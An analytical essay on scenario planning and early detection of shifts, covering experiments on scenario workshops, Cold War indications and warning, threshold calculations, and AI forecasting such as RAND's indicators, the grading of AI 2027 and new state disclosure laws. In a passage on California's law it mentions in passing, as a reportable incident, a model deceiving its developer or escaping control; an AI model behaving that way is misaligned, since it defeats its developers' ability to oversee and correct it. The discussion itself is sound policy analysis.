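Most of these cases are famous because of how they ended. Suppose 100 companies use scenarios, and each has a 20% chance of a spectacular success over ten years whether it uses them or not. About 20 will have an impressive story, even though the scenarios made no difference. Failures such as Schwinn's with the mountain bike are selected the same way, and Kodak's study is well known because Kodak went bankrupt.

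The missing cases include companies that believed a signal and lost, such as AT&T, the supposed sceptic about mobile phones. In 1970 it launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, and expected to have a million in use by 1980. It reportedly spent around $500 million, and the service attracted only a few hundred subscribers. AT&T's managers were right that people would communicate by video, but they were several decades early.

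The sources are selective too. Wack, Jefferson and Wilkinson all worked on Shell's scenarios, and Vecchiato relied on interviews with Shell's managers. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on or derived from Shell's process. Much of the method's reputation therefore rests on Shell's own account of its work.

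## Does scenario planning improve decisions on average?

By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) looked for experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement and found three, all with students. The evidence has grown since then, and it suggests that scenarios change what people think and push them towards options that suit several futures. It doesn't show that companies make better decisions on average, and nobody seems to have tested whether scenario users notice real shifts earlier than others.

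### Planning freight for the next thirty years

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The agencies invited people who knew the region well, including heads of haulage firms, executives and government planners. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. In the morning, each expert worked within one randomly assigned scenario and then answered again. In the afternoon, the experts saw how other groups had rated the investments in other scenarios and answered a third time.

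At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed in recommendation, confidence or both between the first and last answers. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence stayed at about 0.81, where 1 is certainty.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. That makes the two percentages hard to interpret, since people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. The port used a seven-step confidence scale and the state department a four-step one. A finer scale registers more small changes, so the port's higher figure may mean very little.

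The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the morning session at the port, 47% of the judgements that changed had become more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63% for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. Random variation would not follow the scenarios like this. The effect is moderate, though. Out of 132 changes, about 21 more went in the expected direction than the average would predict. The experts had also just discussed and voted on the investments, so some may have been agreeing with their group or with their own vote.

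In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure.

| Option | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible: build specific projects) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible: only set money aside) | 7% | 11% |

Ansoff recommended this kind of response when information is vague. But the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, and after a day spent on uncertainty, some experts may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The significance test also treated the 351 answers as independent, but each expert gave 13 of them. If each expert's answers had a correlation of 0.3, the fall in support for option 1 would shrink from about four standard errors to just under two. Comparing each expert with their own earlier answers would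 recover some of the lost precision.

An experiment with a comparison group supports the same conclusion. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. The scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they focused more on the worst cases. That focus helps when the worst cases are likely enough to matter, but otherwise it leads people to choose more protection than they need.

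### Wider ranges and higher confidence

Two of the student experiments seem to contradict each other. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share, giving a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 students read one scenario, two or none before making forecasts for the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, even when they read two that conflicted.

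Phadnis and colleagues point to differences in design. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students chose topics they knew. The results may also be compatible, because Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence separately from the width of the range. A student who first expects sales of 90 to 110, and later 70 to 140, has good reason to be more confident in the second forecast. Reading a vivid story about the future could both widen a forecaster's range and make the forecaster feel better informed.

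Neither result shows that the forecasts improved, because a range can be too wide as well as too narrow. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) gave 264 people with degrees a typical British house price for August 2021, £264,244, and a diagram of the forces that affect prices, then asked them for a high and a low value for August 2022. Scenario exercises usually ask for "plausible" values. Participants asked for these gave an average range of about £91,000, compared with about £76,000 for those asked for "probable" values and £193,000 for those asked for "surprising" ones.

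So asking for plausible futures may not widen people's thinking much, and changing one word can widen it more. Consistent with this, *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) cites a review in which only half of 22 scenario studies included a break with existing trends. But the official average house price for August 2022 was about £296,000, which was inside the average range of all three groups, so the extra width would have helped only if prices had moved much further.

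The third student experiment, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf in 2013, found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. This is a clear improvement, since wording should not affect a decision. The students also rated their decisions as better, which is weaker evidence because people tend to value a process they have put work into.

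Scenarios can also distort judgement. Schoemaker thought they work partly because people often make the error of judging a detailed chain of events more likely than a single event in it. This error can make a neglected future seem possible, but it can also make an unlikely one seem probable. Balarezo and Nielsen describe an experiment by Lisa Sedor in which financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts after managers explained disappointing results with scenario-like stories. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts based on the first, and were more confident in them.

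### Do scenarios help people change course?

The closest test of how people respond to a shift is a multi-round business game in *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player's old strategy had worked very well. Companies in that position, such as Kodak with film, most need to reconsider.

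The game did not test for false alarms, because changing strategy was always right. A scenario exercise might simply make people more willing to change. Researchers could easily check this by adding games in which the old strategy stays the best one and seeing whether scenario players abandon it more often than others.

Scenarios may sometimes make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past data made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seemed to focus on the scenario that matched the latest figure. When that figure was above average, they gave more weight to the optimistic scenario, and so mistook random movements for real changes. Similarly, a scenario of explosive progress could lead an observer of AI to mistake one unusually strong model for a real change.

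### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles on scenario planning and found too little large-scale evidence for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Only two of the articles tested whether scenario planning is associated with better company performance, and one of those relied on interviews at nine companies. The newer experiments measure such different things that pooling their results would still be difficult.

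The other, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in 2001, covered two British industries. According to Phadnis and colleagues, firms that used scenarios had faster growth and higher profits. But profitable firms can more easily afford planners, so success may have led to scenario planning instead of the reverse. A survey of existing firms also leaves out any that went bankrupt after acting on a scenario. Balarezo and Nielsen call the support for a benefit mild, since the sample was small, the study did not control for other influences, and scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures.

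A later study, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018), handled timing better by surveying large European companies in autumn 2008 and comparing their answers with their results in 2015. It covered corporate foresight as a whole, which includes scanning for weak signals and testing new ideas as well as scenarios. Of the 467 firms invited, 83 gave usable answers. Profit data were found for 70 of these and stock market values for 42.

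Rohrbeck and Kum gave each firm two scores from 1 to 4. The first measured how much foresight the firm needed, given how complex and changeable its industry was. The second measured how developed its foresight was, based on the weakest of three skills (noticing changes, interpreting them and experimenting). They called a firm "vigilant" if the scores matched, "neurotic" if it had more foresight than it needed, "vulnerable" if it fell one level short and "in danger" if it fell further short.

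Vigilant firms averaged 16% profitability in 2015, compared with an industry average of 12%. Vulnerable and neurotic firms averaged about 10%, and firms in danger about 9%. The market value of vigilant firms had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole sample, while that of neurotic firms had fallen by 6%. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth.

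Rohrbeck and Kum counted any gap above 15% as significant and ran no formal test. They list ten vigilant firms among the most profitable, which suggests that the two percentages represent about 10 of 16 firms and 4 of 17. A gap that large would arise by chance around 4% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if they had planned and made only one comparison, but they made several.

They also checked for reverse causation by comparing foresight with profits in 2008. If companies simply had better foresight because they were more profitable, the best performers that year should have been the best prepared, but they were less well prepared than the worst performers.

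Some firms that were doing badly in 2008 would have recovered anyway, and firms at the top could only stay there or fall. This might explain much of why 40% of vigilant firms rose in their industry's ranking, compared with 9% of the others. It can't easily explain why vigilant firms ended up ahead, because chance recoveries would bring the groups closer together but would not reverse their order. Research spending could explain that, because it reduces profits immediately and raises them years later, and companies that spend heavily on research probably also invest in foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum did not control for research spending and recommend doing so in future work.

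Survivorship bias is harder to rule out. Thirteen firms were left out of the profit analysis because no data were available, and some may have failed or been bought. If four of them had been vigilant firms with an average loss of 10%, the vigilant average would have fallen from 16% to about 12%, the industry average. The missing firms could equally have come from the other groups, in which case the study understates the benefit.

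The sample also came from firms that already practised foresight, so it can't show how they compare with firms that don't. The result for neurotic firms suggests that more foresight is not always better, though it probably rests on only a handful of companies. The case descriptions can't establish that foresight improved performance, because Rohrbeck and Kum selected firms that had followed the pattern they predicted. The World Economic Forum (2023) nevertheless reported that they had measured the "impact" of foresight on performance. It would be fairer to say that they found an association between having suitable foresight and later success.

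### A test of early detection

Researchers have measured how scenarios affect confidence, flexibility and, in a game, willingness to change strategy. They have also asked participants whether their organisation has become better at learning or adapting. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, for example, measured perceptions and acknowledged that no research had shown a real gain in agility. No study seems to have compared how soon scenario users and other people recognise a real shift. This gap is serious because noticing change early is one of the main reasons for using the method.

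Some management scholars distrust experiments because a laboratory removes the complexity that makes strategy difficult. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, reply that researchers can test the same idea repeatedly in different settings. They would need to run many such tests, because there are at least 23 ways of building scenarios and few have been tested.

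A trial with real organisations would answer part of the objection. Researchers could randomly assign planning teams either to a scenario exercise or to an equally long workshop that uses the same information to make a single forecast. Every month for two years, each team would see the same 20 series, such as benchmark scores, chip shipments and job vacancies, and estimate the probability that each trend had changed permanently. Before the trial, the researchers would set the rule for identifying real shifts, which they would later apply to data from after the trial.

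The researchers would have to compare the two groups at the same rate of false alarms. Otherwise a team that had learned to expect change everywhere would seem to detect it quickly. With monthly probabilities, the researchers can match the rates by setting a separate alarm threshold for each group.

Suppose teams take nine months on average to recognise a shift, with a standard deviation of six months, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a two-month improvement. If each team faced one shift, the number of teams needed in each group would be

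n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 / 2)² ≈ 141

If each series shifted about once every five years, 20 series would produce about eight shifts in two years. If the eight measurements per team were independent, 18 teams in each group would be enough. But a team that is slow to recognise one shift is probably slow to recognise others, so the number needed in each group is between 18 and 141. Few companies have that many planning teams, but a government that already trains its officials in scenario planning could randomly choose which departments to train first.

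## How can weak signals be tied to decisions in advance?

An organisation can decide what evidence would change its plans before anyone notices a shift. Intelligence services did this routinely during the Cold War, because they couldn't wait for proof of a coming attack or put an army on alert at every rumour. In quiet times, analysts worked out what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel forward or cancelling leave, and then watched for those things. They call the method indications and warning.

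### Two explanations and what each predicts

Combining the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) with *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, gives roughly five steps:

1. Write down at least two explanations that can't both be right.
2. List what an observer should see under each of them, and by when.
3. Drop every item that appears on both lists.
4. For each remaining item, choose a source and a reading that would count.
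5. Set dates on which named people will compare the readings with the lists and decide what to do.

Step 3 is easy to skip. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYAN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Moscow told its officers in London to note how many windows stayed lit at the Ministry of Defence in the evening, and whether Britain was collecting more blood from donors. Officials work late to plan a war but also to finish a budget, so Moscow could not tell from the windows which they were doing. Moscow was also testing only one explanation. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, colleagues who didn't believe in the attack reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them.

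For AI, Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sets out two rival hypotheses. Either AI develops like electricity or computing, and institutions adapt to it, or it breaks with all earlier technologies. Makrehchi proposes five tests:

- whether simple scaling models keep predicting performance
- whether AI materially improves its own training without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm
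- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months

These are sensible places to look, but Makrehchi gives no specific values or dates for them, so two people who disagree could see the same evidence and each conclude they were right. The scaling test may also fail to distinguish the hypotheses, because AI that speeds up its own development could still follow a smooth and predictable curve.

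### A worked table for entry-level jobs

A narrower question is easier to handle. Suppose a labour ministry wants to know why American employers are hiring fewer young people for office work that AI could do. One explanation is that AI has permanently reduced the need for beginners. The other is that the drop is temporary and mostly caused by high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The ministry schedules a review for the end of 2027.

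| Indicator | Expected under replacement | Expected under a slump | Times likelier under replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the monthly payroll series of Brynjolfsson and colleagues (19% in June 2026) | 24% or more | 16% or less | 1.5 |
| Vacancies for beginners in exposed jobs, once hiring elsewhere recovers | Stay low | Recover as well | 3 |
| Hiring of beginners at firms that use AI heavily, against similar firms that don't | Falls further at the heavy users | Falls equally at both | 2 |
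| Output per employee in exposed industries | Rises while firms hire few beginners | Stalls along with hiring | 2 |

The last column shows how much more often the ministry would expect the replacement reading if replacement were true. The figures are invented. A real ministry would have to supply its own, and arguing about them is a good part of the exercise. The payroll gap gets only 1.5 because it was already widening before ChatGPT, and that trend could carry it past 24% even if AI had no effect. The table leaves out layoffs that companies blame on AI because executives may well blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so both explanations predict many such announcements.

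If the ministry starts by giving replacement a 30% chance, the odds are 0.43 to 1. A replacement reading on the payroll gap would multiply the odds by 1.5 and one on the heavy users would multiply them by 2, which together would raise the probability to 56%. If vacancies for beginners then stayed low during a general recovery, the probability would reach 79%. If vacancies recovered instead, and that reading were three times as likely under a slump as under replacement, the probability would fall back to 30%. The multiplication assumes that the readings are independent, but the payroll gap and the vacancies clearly aren't, so 79% is too high. The ministry should also decide in advance what to do if there is no general recovery before the end of 2027, since the most informative row would then stay blank.

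### How strong must the evidence be?

Let p be the probability that the shift is real. If acting needlessly costs C and failing to act on a real shift costs L, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of waiting = p × L

Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The ministry could design a retraining scheme and agree on who would run it, or it could start paying part of the wages of every beginner in exposed jobs.

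| Step | C | L | Act above | Cost of acting at p = 30% | Cost of waiting at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the retraining scheme | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Subsidise beginners' wages | 3 | 1 | 75% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

At 30%, the ministry should design the scheme and leave the subsidy unchanged, and it can do so without first deciding whether it believes in replacement. The same evidence can be ample for one step and far too weak for another, so people often can't settle whether a signal is strong enough until they name the step.

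L is only 1 for the subsidy because it measures what the ministry loses by not taking that particular step, not the total harm from a real shift, which is the same in both rows. If a step costs K whether or not the shift is real, and prevents damage worth D if it is, then acting needlessly costs K and failing to act when the shift is real loses D − K. The threshold is therefore K / D. The scheme costs 1 and would prevent damage worth 10, while the subsidy costs 3 and would prevent damage worth 4. Meteorologists use the same ratio for farmers deciding whether to protect a crop against a possible frost.

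A 10% threshold also means accepting many false alarms. At the threshold, nine in ten actions are needless, about the same share as with the most sensitive alarm in the monthly example at the start, and all ten together cost as much as the one loss they prevent. The threshold is also lower for a step that can be undone. If the ministry could recover half the subsidy after finding that it wasn't needed, C would fall to 1.5 and the threshold to 60%.

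The formula's weak point is its estimates of C and L. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe a common argument that governments should plan for very capable AI soon, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They reply that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution, since one can always name a catastrophe that a measure might prevent. The costs of acting too soon are also harder to see. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that rules prevent. Such costs belong in C. If they raised the C of the retraining scheme from 1 to 4, its threshold would rise to 31%, and a ministry at 30% should narrowly decide against it. So a step deserves a low threshold only if its C is still low after someone has looked for hidden costs. This is usually more likely for drafting a plan than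 for passing a law.

### RAND's indicators, and the argument over trip wires

Sarma and colleagues propose five areas for decision-makers to watch, each tied to a question that divides experts:

- reasoning on unfamiliar problems (are current methods enough?)
- the share of AI research that AI does (will progress feed on itself?)
- measurable gains in productivity (how fast does the economy absorb AI?)
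- the cost of training runs (does spending more still bring better models?)
- abilities with security uses, such as hacking or biology (can models carry out an attack as well as describe one?)

Linking each indicator to a disagreement is the framework's best feature, because it shows whose view a new reading should change. But the starting values need checking. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and RAND's staff directed, fact-checked and revised it. The indicator table places leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. In an earlier chapter, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scores roughly 85% on the same test and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%, compared with about 60% for an average person. The review also gives a doubling time of seven months for time horizons since 2019. That matches its source from March 2025, but METR had published a doubling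 time of about four months in January 2026. An observer who used either value as a baseline would later report an old jump as new.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. They argue that nobody can specify the right threshold far ahead, that people will dispute its meaning when it is reached, and that the proper response will depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. Anthropic's threshold supports their view because it depended on a difference too small to measure.

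Yet the same history can support the opposite conclusion. Governments had made no commitments before AI passed those exams, so it isn't surprising that they did nothing afterwards. Sarma and colleagues seem to agree, because their summary recommends "explicit triggers for reassessment" and gives two examples: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The two positions are compatible if a trigger forces a review but leaves the response open. Under a stricter version, a modest step agreed beforehand would go ahead unless a named official gave written reasons for stopping it.

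The first of RAND's triggers is probably close. At METR's latest pace, the best models would go from tasks that take one working week to tasks that take two around March 2027. METR's tasks come with clearer instructions than most real projects, so people will disagree about whether the trigger has been met, and a review would be the right place to discuss that. The second trigger needs a definition before anyone can use it, because AI might write 90% of the code, run half of the experiments and choose hardly any of the research questions.

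Sarma and colleagues also match the kind of trigger to the kind of policy. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments need years to set up unemployment insurance or retraining, so they have to build these programs before the effects appear. The ministry's two steps are split in the same way.

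### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

The most thorough attempt to check an AI scenario against events concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might automate coding and then AI research during 2027, ending in superintelligence. It gives dated numbers and presents the single most likely course of events, though the team's median forecasts were somewhat later.

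In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared those numbers with what had happened. It gave each a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the aggregate at about 0.65. The scenario's rapid phase was due to begin 21 months after publication and end after 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

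That 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. The mean of the 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The pace for time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the underlying model.

| When | Result |
|---|---|
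| February 2026 | About 65% of the scenario's pace |
| July 2026 | About 75%, on a preliminary count |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90%, after removing expired predictions |
| November 2026 | AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario |

The July figure comes from a note Lifland and Kokotajlo added to their grading. The August range comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November result covers one quantity and can't simply continue the series.

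A single pace also hides how much the scenario's accuracy varies from one prediction to another. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026, and recent estimates put Anthropic at $65 billion. It also implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about three hours in May, which at the recent pace would reach around 14 hours by December. Some predictions were wrong in ways that a pace can't measure. In August the AI Futures Project called public concern about AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen showed no change. It also judged that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

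The graders of *AI 2027* ask whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they didn't say beforehand what would count as veering off. Without such a criterion, graders can keep calling a scenario right but slow for years. A rival scenario with numbers for the same quantities would fix this. Revenue growth, for example, would then support *AI 2027* only if the rival had predicted less growth.

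In November the record was useful in another way, by exposing a wrong forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the forecast they had published in August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of that by November. Because this was on record, nobody could claim afterwards to have expected the speed-up, and they said plainly that the model had been wrong. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

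They were right to move, but it's hard to say how far they should have moved. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, METR's range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for the total would put AI's part between 1.24-fold and 2.6-fold.

A plan needs fixed review dates and a few indicator readings that would trigger an earlier review. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly reviews in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The second review slipped to mid-August because of other work, and the most important evidence of the year then arrived between reviews.

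### Official scenarios

Governments have been more cautious about giving probabilities. In an OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible but don't say how likely each is. In Britain, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, also without likelihoods. GO-Science developed the original set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. It narrowed these to 13 coherent ones, and experts voted for the final five. It has since added a sixth uncertainty, about jobs.

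A ministry can't use the threshold formula on a scenario that has no probability, but it can calculate the threshold first and then ask whether its own estimate is clearly above or below it. Official experts' refusal to rule out a future is nearly enough to justify a step with a 10% threshold, but it doesn't help justify one with a 75% threshold.

Such exercises also go out of date quickly. The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025. In its stalling scenario, AI in 2030 handles tasks that take people hours. In its slowing scenario, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. By METR's measure, AI had already reached the slowing scenario's level by November 2026, so that scenario would now require progress to stop almost at once. Britain's first set of scenarios also dated quickly, since GO-Science wrote it in 2023 and published it only in April 2025.

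GO-Science lists early warning among the uses of its scenarios. To use them that way, a department would need indicators that distinguish one scenario from another, and capability scores alone are not enough. AI progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but in "Open Frontier" freely available models spread, many more people lose work, and security measures fail to contain much of the harm. Hiring figures and the lag of open-weight models behind the leading models would distinguish these two scenarios much earlier than a benchmark could.

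### What the new laws will and won't reveal

American states are starting to require AI developers to disclose information that observers have so far had to request. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

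A less prominent part of the Californian law may be the most useful for detecting slow shifts. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the law requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries bear on the gap between internal and public models, which outsiders can hardly measure. But they are confidential, and the public will get only an annual, anonymised report on incidents, starting in 2027. Officials will therefore be better placed than anyone else outside the companies to notice a change, provided that someone in the office is assigned to compare each quarter's summaries with the last.

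The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The law counts later fine-tuning too, which may put some of them above the threshold. But if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that capable models need, a definition based on computing power will cover fewer and fewer of them.

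Trends in incident counts will be hard to interpret. If reports double from ten to 20 in a year in which AI agents do three times as much work, the rate per hour of work has fallen by a third. Small counts also vary by chance, so an office that averages ten reports a year will get 16 or more about once in 20 years. And in the first years of any reporting duty, companies learn what to report, so the count tends to rise even if nothing else changes.

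The larger limitation is that only events trigger incident reports. California's definition covers only severe events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody files a report because a firm recruited fewer graduates, control of chips became more concentrated, or officials stopped questioning a system's recommendations. A steady acceleration of AI research wouldn't be reported either, unless something went wrong along the way. Audits could cover some of this if auditors recorded the same quantities every year, but Illinois will have at most three rounds of audits by the end of 2030, too few to show a trend break.

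### When people react to the indicators

If an indicator matters, someone has a reason to influence it. Before the October 1973 war, Egypt repeatedly called up its reserves and sent them home again. Israel mobilised in the spring, at some expense, for an attack that didn't come, and in the autumn its intelligence chiefs mistook the real preparations for another exercise.

AI companies have commercial motives to do something similar. Sarma and colleagues give several examples. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which its o3 model did well in December 2024, and had access to most of the problems. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day of the result. OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained on the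 problems, but outsiders could not rule it out. A threshold also gives companies a reason to report a number just below it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest tests with new questions every month, problems that a program generates on the spot, and question sets that evaluators keep secret. They also recommend watching several imperfect indicators together, which helps most if some, such as payrolls and revenue, are expensive to fake. An observer can also track the difference between a model's scores on public and secret tests. If every developer inflates its scores by the same amount each year, the slope of the trend stays accurate. But a sudden increase in tuning looks like a trend break on the public test, and only the secret test would reveal it.

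Forecasts can also alter what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target for the whole industry, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of imminent superintelligence might attract money and speed AI up, or frighten governments into slowing it down. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause, so they hope for a slowdown.

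One reply is to forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes. GO-Science assumes no action by the British government, and since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. This makes the forecast clearer but harder to test, because if a government slows AI down, nobody will learn whether the original date was right. Forecasts for the next three months largely avoid this problem. Few laws pass and few data centres open within three months of someone reading a forecast, so forecasters can still score those predictions even if their warnings about later years lead to intervention.
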